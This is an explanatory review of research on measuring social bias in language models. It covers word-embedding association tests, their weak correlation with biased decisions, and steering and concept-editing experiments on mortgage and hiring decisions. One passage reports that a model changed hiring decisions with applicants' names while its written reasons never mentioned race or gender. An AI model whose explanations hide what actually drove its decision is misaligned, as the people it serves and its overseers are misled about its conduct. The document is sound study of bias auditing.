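Association tests for language models are adapted from psychology's Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing one of two keys while a computer times them. Sorting faster when "female" shares a key with "family" than when it shares one with "career" is taken as a sign that the person associates women with family. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan replaced the reaction times with a comparison of word embeddings, which are vectors trained so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) describes their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) as a set of ten tests, each with two lists of target words and two lists of attribute words. One test compares European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words.

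WEAT measures the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0.

Let X and Y be the target lists, say career words and family words, and let A and B be the attribute lists, say male words and female words. Each target word w gets an association score, which is its average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B:

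s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B.

The effect size compares the scores of the two target lists:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y).

Suppose "salary" has an average cosine of 0.35 with the male words and 0.25 with the female words, which gives it a score of 0.10, and "office" scores 0.06. Of the family words, "wedding" scores −0.02 and "cousin" 0.02. The career words average 0.08 and the family words average 0, so the difference is 0.08. The four scores have a sample standard deviation of about 0.052, and the effect size is 0.08/0.052, or about 1.55. (Dividing by the population standard deviation instead would give 1.79.)

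An effect size of 1.55 is large, since the maximum is 2, but it comes from a difference of 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. If every score were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.55, because it measures how cleanly the two lists separate and gives little information about how far apart they are. A difference of 0.08 might affect a system that uses the vectors even if a difference of 0.008 would not.

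Caliskan and colleagues test for significance by shuffling the target words between the two lists and counting how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the real one. In the toy case, the four target words can be split into two pairs in only six ways. The real split is the most extreme of the six, so the one-sided p-value is 1/6, far from significant. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns that a large effect size does not guarantee significance, as the toy case shows. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

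### Sentence models and the trouble with templates

WEAT needs one vector per word. Newer models such as Google's BERT (2018) compute a word's vector from the sentence it appears in, so "stick" has different vectors in "a stick" and "let's stick to it". In 2019, May and colleagues adapted the test by putting each word into a bland template such as "This is the ___" and comparing vectors for whole sentences. Another adaptation leaves a gap for a pronoun and measures the probabilities the model gives "he" and "she", then corrects for "he" often being more likely regardless of the sentence.

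The templates are supposed to add no meaning of their own. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*. They drew 20 random sets of ten stereotypically female occupations and 20 of ten stereotypically male ones, then measured gender bias on each set with several templates. Neutral templates should have ranked the sets in roughly the same order, but many of the correlations between templates were weak, and some were negative. Even "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words, gave results with a slight negative correlation. The results were more consistent when they used the vector for the occupation word instead of the vector for the whole sentence.

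This is a problem of reliability, which is whether equivalent ways of taking a measurement give the same answer. Validity is whether the measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. Poor reliability limits how well a test can predict anything, by a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

If an association test and a measure of biased decisions each have a reliability of 0.5, and the underlying quantities correlate at 0.8, the expected correlation between the two measures is only 0.4. A weak correlation could therefore mean that associations have little to do with decisions, or only that the templates are unreliable. Averaging over many templates would help only with the unreliability.

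### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

Intrinsic measures assess a model's internal representations without giving it a task. WEAT is the usual example. Extrinsic measures assess the model's behaviour on a task, such as the difference between how often a hiring model selects qualified men and qualified women. Orgad and Belinkov (2022) point out in *Choose Your Lenses* that such a difference clearly means the system overlooks qualified women. It is unclear how anyone is affected when male names lie closer than female names to career words. They reviewed 36 papers on gender bias, mostly about ways of reducing it, and found that about a third reported only intrinsic measures.

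The line between intrinsic and extrinsic measures is less clear for chat models, whose internal vectors are often not public. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) treat the word associations a model produces when prompted as a stand-in for its internal representation, and so as an intrinsic measure. They note that implicit and explicit bias differ in how openly the bias shows, which is a separate distinction, so a model can express implicit bias in its output.

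An association in a chatbot's reply can be a representational harm regardless of what it predicts, but one encoded only in a vector affects nobody until a system uses it. Researchers have usually worried about associations in vectors because they expected some system to use them.

### Hundreds of models and no reliable correlation

Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to show that text contains the associations psychologists find in people. Later researchers used it to judge whether they had made a model fairer, assuming that less bias in the embedding meant less bias in the application. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no study that had confirmed this assumption, and tested it directly in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

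They used two common types of embedding, word2vec and fastText, and two tasks. The first was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed", a biased system is more likely to get "she" wrong when the pronoun refers to the physician. The second was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For each task they measured gaps in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

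Measuring a correlation requires many models with different amounts of bias, so the researchers created them in two ways. One was to remove stereotypical sentences from the training text to reduce bias, or anti-stereotypical ones to increase it. The other was to move pairs of words such as "she" and "housekeeper" apart or together in a finished embedding. After each change, they measured WEAT again, trained a new system on the altered embedding, and measured the gap in its performance.

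No relationship between WEAT and performance gaps held across tasks, languages and embeddings. The best case was coreference with word2vec, where WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the gaps in both precision and recall. With fastText, the same task showed no significant correlation. (fastText builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, so changing one word disturbs others.) English hate-speech detection showed no overall relationship. Spanish hate-speech detection showed no overall positive correlation for bias against women or migrants, and one of the correlations for women was negative.

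In English hate-speech detection, recall had a moderate positive correlation with WEAT when the researchers altered the finished embedding and a moderate negative one when they altered the training text. The two cancelled out in the combined data. Noise alone does not explain this reversal well, because random error pulls a correlation towards zero and has no tendency to reverse it. The reversal suggests that the same change in WEAT can accompany quite different changes in the system. Even before any alteration, the gap in precision depended on the embedding. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

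Some of the failure came from bad measurement. Existing Spanish versions of WEAT were literal translations. Almost all their nouns for both science and art are grammatically feminine, which affects where an embedding places them. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues rebuilt the word lists to correct this, but they had fewer data points in Spanish than in English.

### What happens when both measures use the same words

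Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the earlier study had often compared two different biases. One of its WEAT lists measures the association of boys with maths and girls with the arts, while the coreference test measures the association of men with physicians and women with secretaries. An embedding could have one of these stereotypes without the other.

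They took the words for WEAT from each task's data. For coreference, these were the stereotypically male and female jobs in the test sentences, and "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose words characteristic of hateful tweets, harmless tweets and each group. They then made 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias and correlated the two measures. The table gives the range of correlations across both types of embedding and three measures of performance.

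| Task | WEAT with words from the task | WEAT with its standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

The correlation of 0.9 in the coreference row shows that WEAT is not just noise, because a noisy measure could not correlate that strongly with anything. A second intrinsic measure, based on a classifier, also did better with matched words, though its correlations with coreference bias were only 0.56 to 0.67. The original word lists measured something else, so they were not valid for this task.

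The change in the words measured may not explain the whole improvement, though, because Katô and Miyao also changed the words they used to make the embeddings more or less biased. In the first column, they moved job words towards or away from gendered words and then tested a system on those jobs. In the second, they moved words for careers, maths and the arts, which may hardly have affected how a system handles "physician" and "secretary". If so, there was little variation in coreference bias for WEAT to predict. The 0.9 also comes from altered copies of an embedding, so it doesn't show that WEAT would correctly rank two unaltered embeddings from different developers.

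Even with matched words, only one of the 12 correlations for hate speech was significant at the 5% level, which is roughly what chance would produce. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference, like WEAT, depends on the link between two particular words, while a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. That seems plausible, but they did not test it. Even for coreference, embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still had a performance gap of about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, so a score of zero did not mean unbiased performance.

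Orgad and Belinkov found that the correlation between an intrinsic measure and biased behaviour also depends on the texts used for the measurement. They studied models that predict a person's occupation from a short biography, each trained on a different version of the data. One version left out words such as "he" and "she", and others had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The intrinsic measure was how easily a probe could extract gender from the model's representation, which differs from WEAT. When the probe ran on the biographies, the measure correlated well with bias in the models' predictions, with an r² of 0.567 (the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with the other). When it ran on the coreference sentences about physicians and secretaries, r² fell to 0.025.

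The models and their predictions were the same in both cases, so the drop must come from the intrinsic measure. A probe on biographies measures how much gender information the model carries while performing its task. A probe on sentences from another task may measure something real and repeatable, but it has little bearing on the biographies.

Extrinsic measures have a similar problem. Over 90% of the nurses in the biographies are women, so Orgad and Belinkov balanced the test data to give every occupation equal numbers of men and women. One fairness measure, which compares the groups among people who get the same prediction, fell from 1.94 to 0.74 when they balanced the data by repeating biographies, but rose to 9.15 when they deleted some instead. The gap in true positive rates barely changed. A weak correlation between an intrinsic and an extrinsic measure may therefore result from a problem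 with either one.

Delobelle and colleagues also compared several intrinsic measures with occupation prediction across five language models. Only some correlated strongly with it, including a version of WEAT that uses the target word's vector. With only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, so these results can't show which measure is best.

### Chat models that pass explicit tests

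By 2024 the leading chat models did well on standard bias tests. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that when questions in one benchmark lacked the information needed to answer them, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly replied "not enough info" 98% of the time. It also largely refused to agree with stereotypical statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Bai, Wang and colleagues suspected that the benchmarks were missing some bias, so they adapted the Implicit Association Test to need only the model's replies.

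The prompt lists words and asks the model to write one of two labels after each, for example "Julia" or "Ben" after words such as "wedding" and "office". The score is

(share of Julia's words that are about family) + (share of Ben's words that are about careers) − 1.

The score is 1 if every word follows the stereotype, 0 if there is no pattern, and −1 if every word goes against it. Given eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all the pleasant words and "black" after all the unpleasant words, which scores 1. Given 14 school subjects, it assigned five of the seven sciences to "boy" and five of the seven humanities to "girl", which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

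As with WEAT's effect size, a high score reflects the consistency of an association more than its strength. The model must label every word, so a weak association that always goes in the same direction could produce a score of 1. The model also gives all its answers in one reply, so its first few pairings may influence the rest.

Bai and colleagues gave the test to eight models from 2023 and 2024, using 33,600 prompts about 21 stereotypes, and found biased associations for 19 of them. They then built a decision test to match. In one version, the model invents profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and recommends which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. In another, it recommends a Black and a white candidate for jobs as a secretary and an executive. The models' decisions were biased against marginalised groups on average, though less strongly than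 their associations. (For sexual orientation the bias ran the other way and favoured gay candidates.)

To test whether associations predict decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do the association and decision tasks in the same prompt, then fitted a logistic regression. The coefficient was 0.986, which means the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high (e^0.986) for each 1-point increase in the association score. (The paper calls this an increase in the "chance", but the figure applies to the odds.) If GPT-4 made a discriminatory decision half the time with a score of 0, it would do so about 73% of the time with a score of 1. Scores from OpenAI's separate embedding models, which the researchers used because GPT-4's own vectors are not public, predicted the decisions less well.

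This is the best evidence here that an association test can predict what a chat model does, but the design makes a link easy to find. GPT-4 recommends a workshop for Julia in the same conversation in which it has already listed her name with "wedding", and language models tend to stay consistent with their earlier output. A cleaner test would use separate conversations. The decision task also closely resembles the association test, with workshops in place of words. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may make the test less realistic, but argue that it also shows why closely matched tests predict better. Katô and Miyao's coreference result supports that argument.

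Association scores were less useful for comparing models. Larger models tended to have stronger biased associations, but bias in decisions seemed unrelated to size, so someone choosing a model by its association score could easily have chosen badly. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus made the most biased decisions of the eight models.

GPT-4 also showed much less bias when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no than when it compared two people. It said yes to 91% of questions about whether female students should study science and to 100% of questions about whether they should study humanities. A recruiter choosing between two finalists makes the kind of comparison that brought out the bias, while the housing agency scores each applicant separately, which is closer to the yes-or-no version.

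### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have found the same contrast between explicit and indirect tests. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias when it asked models directly, but most of them paired "transgender" with negative words and "cisgender" with positive ones in a word-association test, regardless of language. These results do not show which test better predicts how a model would treat a transgender patient or job applicant.

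*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports that the status a model associates with a group does not reliably predict whether that association affects the model's decisions. The seven-task comparison by Kumar and colleagues is consistent with this. GPT-5.4-mini was strongly biased when choosing between people but showed little of that bias when completing sentences, a task closer to word association.

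The same model's association scores can also change depending on whether it reasons in writing before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Bai and colleagues' word test to models with and without this reasoning, and reports that reasoning selectively reduces the bias. An auditor who tests a model without reasoning may therefore learn little about a product that uses it.

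How developers adapt a model to a task may explain part of the disagreement between studies. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews work that found weak or negligible correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic bias after fine-tuning (further training on the task), and other work that found stronger correlations when researchers only prompted the model. This difference is plausible because fine-tuning changes the numbers inside the model and prompting does not. However, most of the work the paper reviews concerned tasks such as summarising text, rather than decisions based on a person's records.

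*Bias after Prompting* (2025) tries to remove the mismatch in earlier comparisons by using the same kind of score before and after prompting. It measures how far a model leans towards male or female pronouns for each occupation, then correlates the two sets of scores, counting 0.7 or more as strong. A strong correlation would show that the occupations keep their relative positions, but the model could still become more or less biased overall. If "nurse" moved from −0.4 to 0, "engineer" moved from 0.4 to 0.8, and every other occupation shifted by the same amount, the correlation would be 1 even though the model no longer linked nurses with women.

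There is also no agreed extrinsic measure of bias for an association test to predict. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten tests of output bias on ten leading models, and the tests ranked the models differently. An association score that closely matched the ranking from one test therefore could not closely match the rankings from all the others.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that developers can either search for the particular word lists, model and task for which an intrinsic measure works, or test the application itself, which may be no more effort. Bai and colleagues reply that nobody can list every decision a general-purpose chatbot might make, so a quick association test is useful as a first warning. Both positions are reasonable, and they are compatible if developers treat a high score as a reason to test the relevant decisions but don't take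 a low score as evidence that those decisions are unbiased. The housing agency has only one decision to check, so it can run matched applications through its model. Neither approach can establish whether the association causes the biased decision, because the two would also be correlated if both came from the same training text. Testing for causation requires steering experiments, which change the model's internal activations.

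## Language models that encode group membership yet decide equally

A language model may encode group membership without using it, like the toy voucher model with a weight of zero for district. Language models have billions of weights, so nobody can check this by reading them. Researchers instead alter a model's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer, and see whether its decision changes. Researchers have done this in three studies of lending and hiring, and in each they conclude that a model can pass an ordinary test of its decisions and still be prone to bias, but their evidence varies considerably in strength.

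### Equal approval in a paired test

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested mortgage decisions by Gemma-3-12B-IT, a downloadable Google model trained to follow instructions. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. Because nothing else differs within a pair, any difference in the decision must come from the name. Economists have long used this design to study employers, by sending out matching résumés under different names.

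The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. It treated the two applications differently in only 22 pairs, approving just the white-associated name in 12 and just the Black-associated name in 10. Chance could easily produce that split (p = 0.83). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about half a percentage point in favour of the Black-associated names to three-quarters of a point in favour of the white-associated ones, which rules out a sizeable effect. The model approved applicants with higher credit scores more often, so its decisions did depend on the content of the applications.

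A model that treats applicants equally within pairs can still violate demographic parity. If real Black and white applicants had different credit scores, the model could approve them at different rates even if their names had no effect on its decisions.

### The average difference between the groups

Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations for the two applications in each pair. They used the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. For each layer l they calculated the mean difference vector

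μ_l = average over all pairs of (activation with the Black-associated name − activation with the white-associated name).

Suppose there are only two pairs and each activation has two entries. The activations are (10, 5) and (9, 5) in the first pair, and (8, 7) and (7, 6) in the second. The differences are then (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their mean, μ, is (1, 0.5). Averaging over many pairs removes most of what is specific to one name or application and leaves what the Black-associated versions have in common.

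In Gemma-3, the length of the difference vector μ grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying information about race and then suppressing it just before answering. The raw lengths are weak evidence for that, because the size of the activations also changes from layer to layer. Relative to the activations, μ was about 1% both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. Such models also rescale their activations at the very end, so if the last measurement came after that step, the fall to 8 may be mostly a change of scale.

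How easily the groups can be told apart also depends on how much activations vary within each group, so the length of μ alone does not measure group separation either. A shift of 1% could leave the groups easy or hard to tell apart, so it does not limit how large the gap in decisions can be.

### Steering as a causal test

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it processes an input. Tripathy and Buckmann used

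new activation = old activation ± α × μ_l,

where a plus sign pushes the activation towards the Black-associated average, a minus sign pushes it towards the white-associated average, and α sets the strength. If the decision changes, the added vector caused the change, which is something a probe cannot establish.

They steered the model on 100 pairs of applications. Before steering, it had approved 32 applications with white-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. They tried steering strengths up to 40 at every second layer.

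| Original decision | Direction of push | Effect in Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|
| White-associated name, approved | towards Black | almost all became denials in layers 18 to 24 at strength 40 |
| Black-associated name, approved | towards white | few changed |
| White-associated name, denied | towards Black | few changed |
| Black-associated name, denied | towards white | few changed |

Tripathy and Buckmann reason that if the model treated race symmetrically, the first two rows would match each other, as would the last two. They call the mismatch an asymmetric latent bias that is not visible in the equal approval rates.

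But the first two rows should differ for almost any vector that affects the decision. Suppose the model approves an application when its margin, the score for "approve" minus the score for "deny", is above zero. If a push towards Black lowers the margin by 3, the opposite push should raise it by about 3. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) reports this pattern with a vector for a different behaviour, which moved the paper's score by 4.23 when added and by −3.90 when subtracted. A push towards white would therefore move the margins of approved applications further above zero, and a push towards Black would move those of denied applications further below zero, so neither could reverse a decision.

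Only the last row is surprising, since a push towards white should have turned some denials into approvals. Possibly the approvals had narrow margins and the denials did not. For example, a push of 3 would reverse an approval with a margin of 2 but not a denial with a margin of −6. Steering approved and denied applications with equally narrow margins would test this.

### Whether a large push reveals bias

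The vector was about 1% as long as a typical activation, and the researchers multiplied it by up to 40, so the largest pushes were about 40% as long as the activation. A strength of 1 corresponds to the average effect of changing the name. In the paired test, the researchers had already changed the name 1,500 times, which altered 22 decisions. At a strength of 40, the model's activations are probably unlike any that a real application would produce. The model might deny the loan because the push overwhelms a mechanism that normally keeps race out of the decision, or because a large enough push in that direction disrupts the calculation, even though race plays no part in the model's ordinary decisions.

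A model whose activations have been disrupted can still produce what looks like a decision. Tripathy and Buckmann allowed the model to answer only "A" for approve or "B" for deny, so even a badly disrupted model would give one of the two. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that a smaller Gemma model rejected every applicant when they deleted a randomly chosen part of its activations. General damage cannot fully explain Gemma-3's denials, though, because an equally large shift in the opposite direction left most approvals in place. The effect therefore depended on the direction of the shift, but this does not establish that the direction mattered because it represents race.

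Tripathy and Buckmann tried to answer it with a placebo. They built difference vectors from pairs in which both names were associated with the same race, and these vectors reversed far fewer approvals. But the placebo vectors were also much shorter, so multiplying them by the same number produced a smaller shift. If both names in each pair came at random from one list, their differences would mostly cancel when averaged, whatever the model had encoded. A better comparison would use random vectors scaled to the same length as μ, but they report none.

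Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models towards or away from behaviours such as flattery and refusal at 109 settings. The learned vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12 points on average, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. So a large push in a random direction does not usually produce a particular behaviour, which makes it more plausible that the race vector would also have more effect than random vectors. Steering also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by about 10 points on average, even at settings chosen to lower scores by no more than 3 points on each of three general tests.

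Passing that test would still leave some doubt, because a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to almost any given direction, which makes it easy to outperform. Luo and colleagues also built tougher comparison vectors from the original examples by randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as positive. Their real vector outperformed all 320 random ones, but four of 320 shuffled vectors outperformed it. All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, with cosines above 0.8, so this result does not show that the real vector was meaningless. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how closely each comparison vector matches the real one.

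Tripathy and Buckmann also took difference vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed every approval at a strength of only 10. They conclude that the late difference is a decision-relevant signal rather than noise. But the late vectors are much longer than the one from layer 24, so the same strength can produce a larger change. Random vectors of equal length would again show how much of the effect comes from length.

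Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decided equally in the paired test, and their difference vectors also grew across the layers, but steering had different effects than in Gemma-3. In Qwen2.5, steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names and in later layers, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma-3. In Llama-3.1, steering did not reliably reverse decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below one half, a sign that the model's output had become incoherent. This failure does not show that Llama-3.1 is free of racial associations. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering is less reliable when the differences within individual pairs point in inconsistent directions or when the two sets of activations overlap.

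A similar model has the reverse of Gemma-3's asymmetry, which is easier to explain if the effect of a large push depends on details of each model's internal geometry than if the asymmetry reflects a prejudice learned from society. Tripathy and Buckmann show that equal decisions can coexist with a consistent internal difference, and that an enlarged copy of that difference can change decisions in at least two models. They have not shown that race influences the decisions these models ordinarily make. They also report that unequal decisions could be reintroduced into a model that had passed the paired test.

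Nguyen and Tan used a smaller intervention. They searched the 2,048-dimensional activations of Gemma 2B for a 500-dimensional part that carried race. They then replaced one applicant's values in that part with those of another applicant, whose name could suggest a different race. In a college admissions task, the resulting decision matched the one the model would have made with the other applicant's name up to 85% of the time, on test cases balanced so that guessing would do no better than chance. The inserted values came from real prompts, so the changes were of a natural size. This is better evidence that a model uses what it encodes, but Gemma 2B was already deciding unequally before the intervention, admitting 62% of applicants with white-associated names and 50% of those with Black-associated names.

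### Internal estimates of expertise

A model might also disadvantage a group indirectly, by representing its members as less competent. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this in three models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They averaged each model's activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", did the same for sentences a beginner might write, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, e, is the expertise direction. The expertise score of a prompt is how far its activation h extends along that direction:

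E = (h · e) / |e|.

They gave the models questions from 20 occupations, each followed by a remark about the person asking, such as "For reference, I'm a woman." They measured behaviour by the reading level of the answer, which combines sentence length, word length and the share of unfamiliar words, on the assumption that a model will write more complex text for someone it represents as an expert. Steering along e raised the reading level and steering against it lowered it. The score also varied as expected with relevant facts, since answers to a developer asking about code generally scored higher than answers to someone from an unrelated occupation.

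The same direction also affected the models' hiring recommendations. The models reviewed 111 résumés for an IT job, each under names suggesting a Black or white man or woman. The table shows the percentage of candidates they recommended hiring.

| Model | Steered towards expertise | No steering | Steered away from expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6 | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4 | 78.4 | 52.7 |
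| Llama-3-8B | 98.9 | 95.3 | 41.2 |

These figures show that steering along the direction can change hiring decisions, at least downwards, but not that the direction represents expertise alone. Fuentes and Mueller found that it largely overlaps with directions for leadership, collaboration and other favourable traits, so steering may simply make a candidate seem better in general. In Llama-3-8B, the candidates whom the model rejected without steering had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so a direction that changes decisions when researchers add it may not explain the decisions a model makes without it.

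There is a hidden demographic bias only if group membership also changes the expertise score. Fuentes and Mueller claim that gender, race and socioeconomic status all change it, even where behaviour does not differ. For example, they report higher scores for Black and Hispanic users in Gemma-2-9B. But in the caption of their chart of expertise scores and reading levels, they report no significant differences by gender or race. Similarly, they claim in the main text on hiring that internal signals differ between groups, but in the appendix they report no significant differences by race or gender in hiring rates or expertise scores.

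Socioeconomic status is therefore the clearest case of an irrelevant attribute that changes the expertise score. It also changed the reading level of the answers, so this bias was visible in behaviour and an ordinary audit could have found it. The averages do not support the claim of a hidden race or gender bias, though it may still be true, particularly for some occupations, where the study reports larger differences.

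The hiring data are also a weak test of equality. With 111 résumés per group, the margin of error on each of Gemma-2-2B's hiring rates is about 9 percentage points, far wider than in the mortgage study. Because the same résumés appeared under every kind of name, comparing the decisions on each résumé under different names could detect much smaller gaps than comparing the four group averages.

### Gaps that appear in a different context

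Without altering any activations, Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found more direct evidence that equal decisions can be fragile. They first gave models résumés and a short hiring prompt that told them not to discriminate, and race and gender made little difference. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

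Gaps in interview rates then rose to as much as 12 percentage points. With Meta's company description, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps that emerged favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps were similar in size after they removed those passages.

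The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, but it never mentioned race or gender in its explanations. It recommended interviewing one candidate because of long technical experience and military discipline, then rejected the same résumé under another name because the experience was mostly in government.

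An employer might write any of the prompts in these tests, so the results do not depend on forcing the model into an unnatural state. A model that encodes race without using it in one prompt can use it in another. One possible reason, suggested by Kumar and colleagues, is that safety training teaches models to suppress bias mainly on tasks that look like tests of bias. A bare résumé with a name that suggests the applicant's race may look more like such a test than a long prompt about company culture.

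Later audits find gaps in the same direction for many recent models, but the gaps are generally smaller. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications, matched to real job advertisements. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-associated names by 2.1 points. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no gap by race or gender. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the 3-point gap, although it decided equally in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test.

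The direction of bias varies. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reviews an audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men but higher scores to Black women. It also describes a test in which software that retrieves résumés by comparing vectors favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons.

### Editing the race and gender directions

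Karvonen and Marks then tried to close the gaps by changing the activations of four downloadable models, using a method called affine concept editing.

1. Run the model on prompts about Black and white people, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by how much it normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the race direction, u.
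3. Measure how far each group's average extends along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model processes a new résumé, move every activation v along u until its value there is b:

new v = v − (v · u − b) × u.

Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and the groups' averages have values of 4 and 2 along it, so the midpoint b is 3. An activation of (5, 2.5) has a value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5. The edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (3.8, 0.9), whose value is 3. The edit gives every other activation a value of 3 along u too, and leaves the part at right angles to u unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer and every word. Setting the value to the midpoint rather than to zero keeps activations closer to their usual range. In early trials, setting it to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

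The edit reduced gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 in all of them. It also worked on information other than names. When the researchers anonymised the résumés and added membership of an alumni network, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges by up to 7.6 points. Editing the models with a race direction calculated from a separate set of prompts removed most of that gap.

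This is a different kind of evidence from Tripathy and Buckmann's. Adding a large vector shows that the vector can change a decision. Here the models' decisions already differed by race, and removing variation along u eliminated most of the difference, which suggests that the models were relying on that variation. A comparison with random directions edited in the same way would strengthen the evidence.

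A model can close the gap between groups and still decide badly, for example by rejecting everyone. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate in the realistic setting rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that does not fully explain the rise in this model. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the less favoured group would lift the average by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add 6 more. Even in this extreme case the total is 12 points, less than the observed 13.5, so the edit must have changed something besides the treatment of race and gender. Gemma-3 12B also lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The other three models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 points, and their acceptance rates changed less.

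The edit removes variation along one direction for race and one for gender, but it does not erase group membership from the model. A probe might still find both attributes elsewhere in the activations. Tripathy and Buckmann tried and failed to trace race to particular components of Gemma-3 with sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into simpler features. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that racial and ethnic cues are spread over many internal units, and attributes biased output to how a model uses those cues rather than to their presence.

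### Where editing carries over and where it fails

Shortly before, Nguyen and Tan had tried a similar idea with less success. They replaced the race-related part of the model's activation for each applicant with an average over all races, which reduced Gemma 2B's bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. The part they found using admissions prompts also reduced bias on hiring prompts. But when they presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit cut the acceptance rate from 41% to about 4%. In Llama 3.2 3B, an edit learned on one kind of prompt did not meaningfully reduce bias on others.

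Karvonen and Marks knew of this failure and deliberately took their directions from artificial prompts, then tested them on real résumés. Their edit changes much less of the activation, and their models are several times larger, so either difference might explain the better result. They tested only two racial groups and two genders, and their prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. Anyone using such an edit in a new setting would need to repeat the paired test there and measure acceptance rates for each group.

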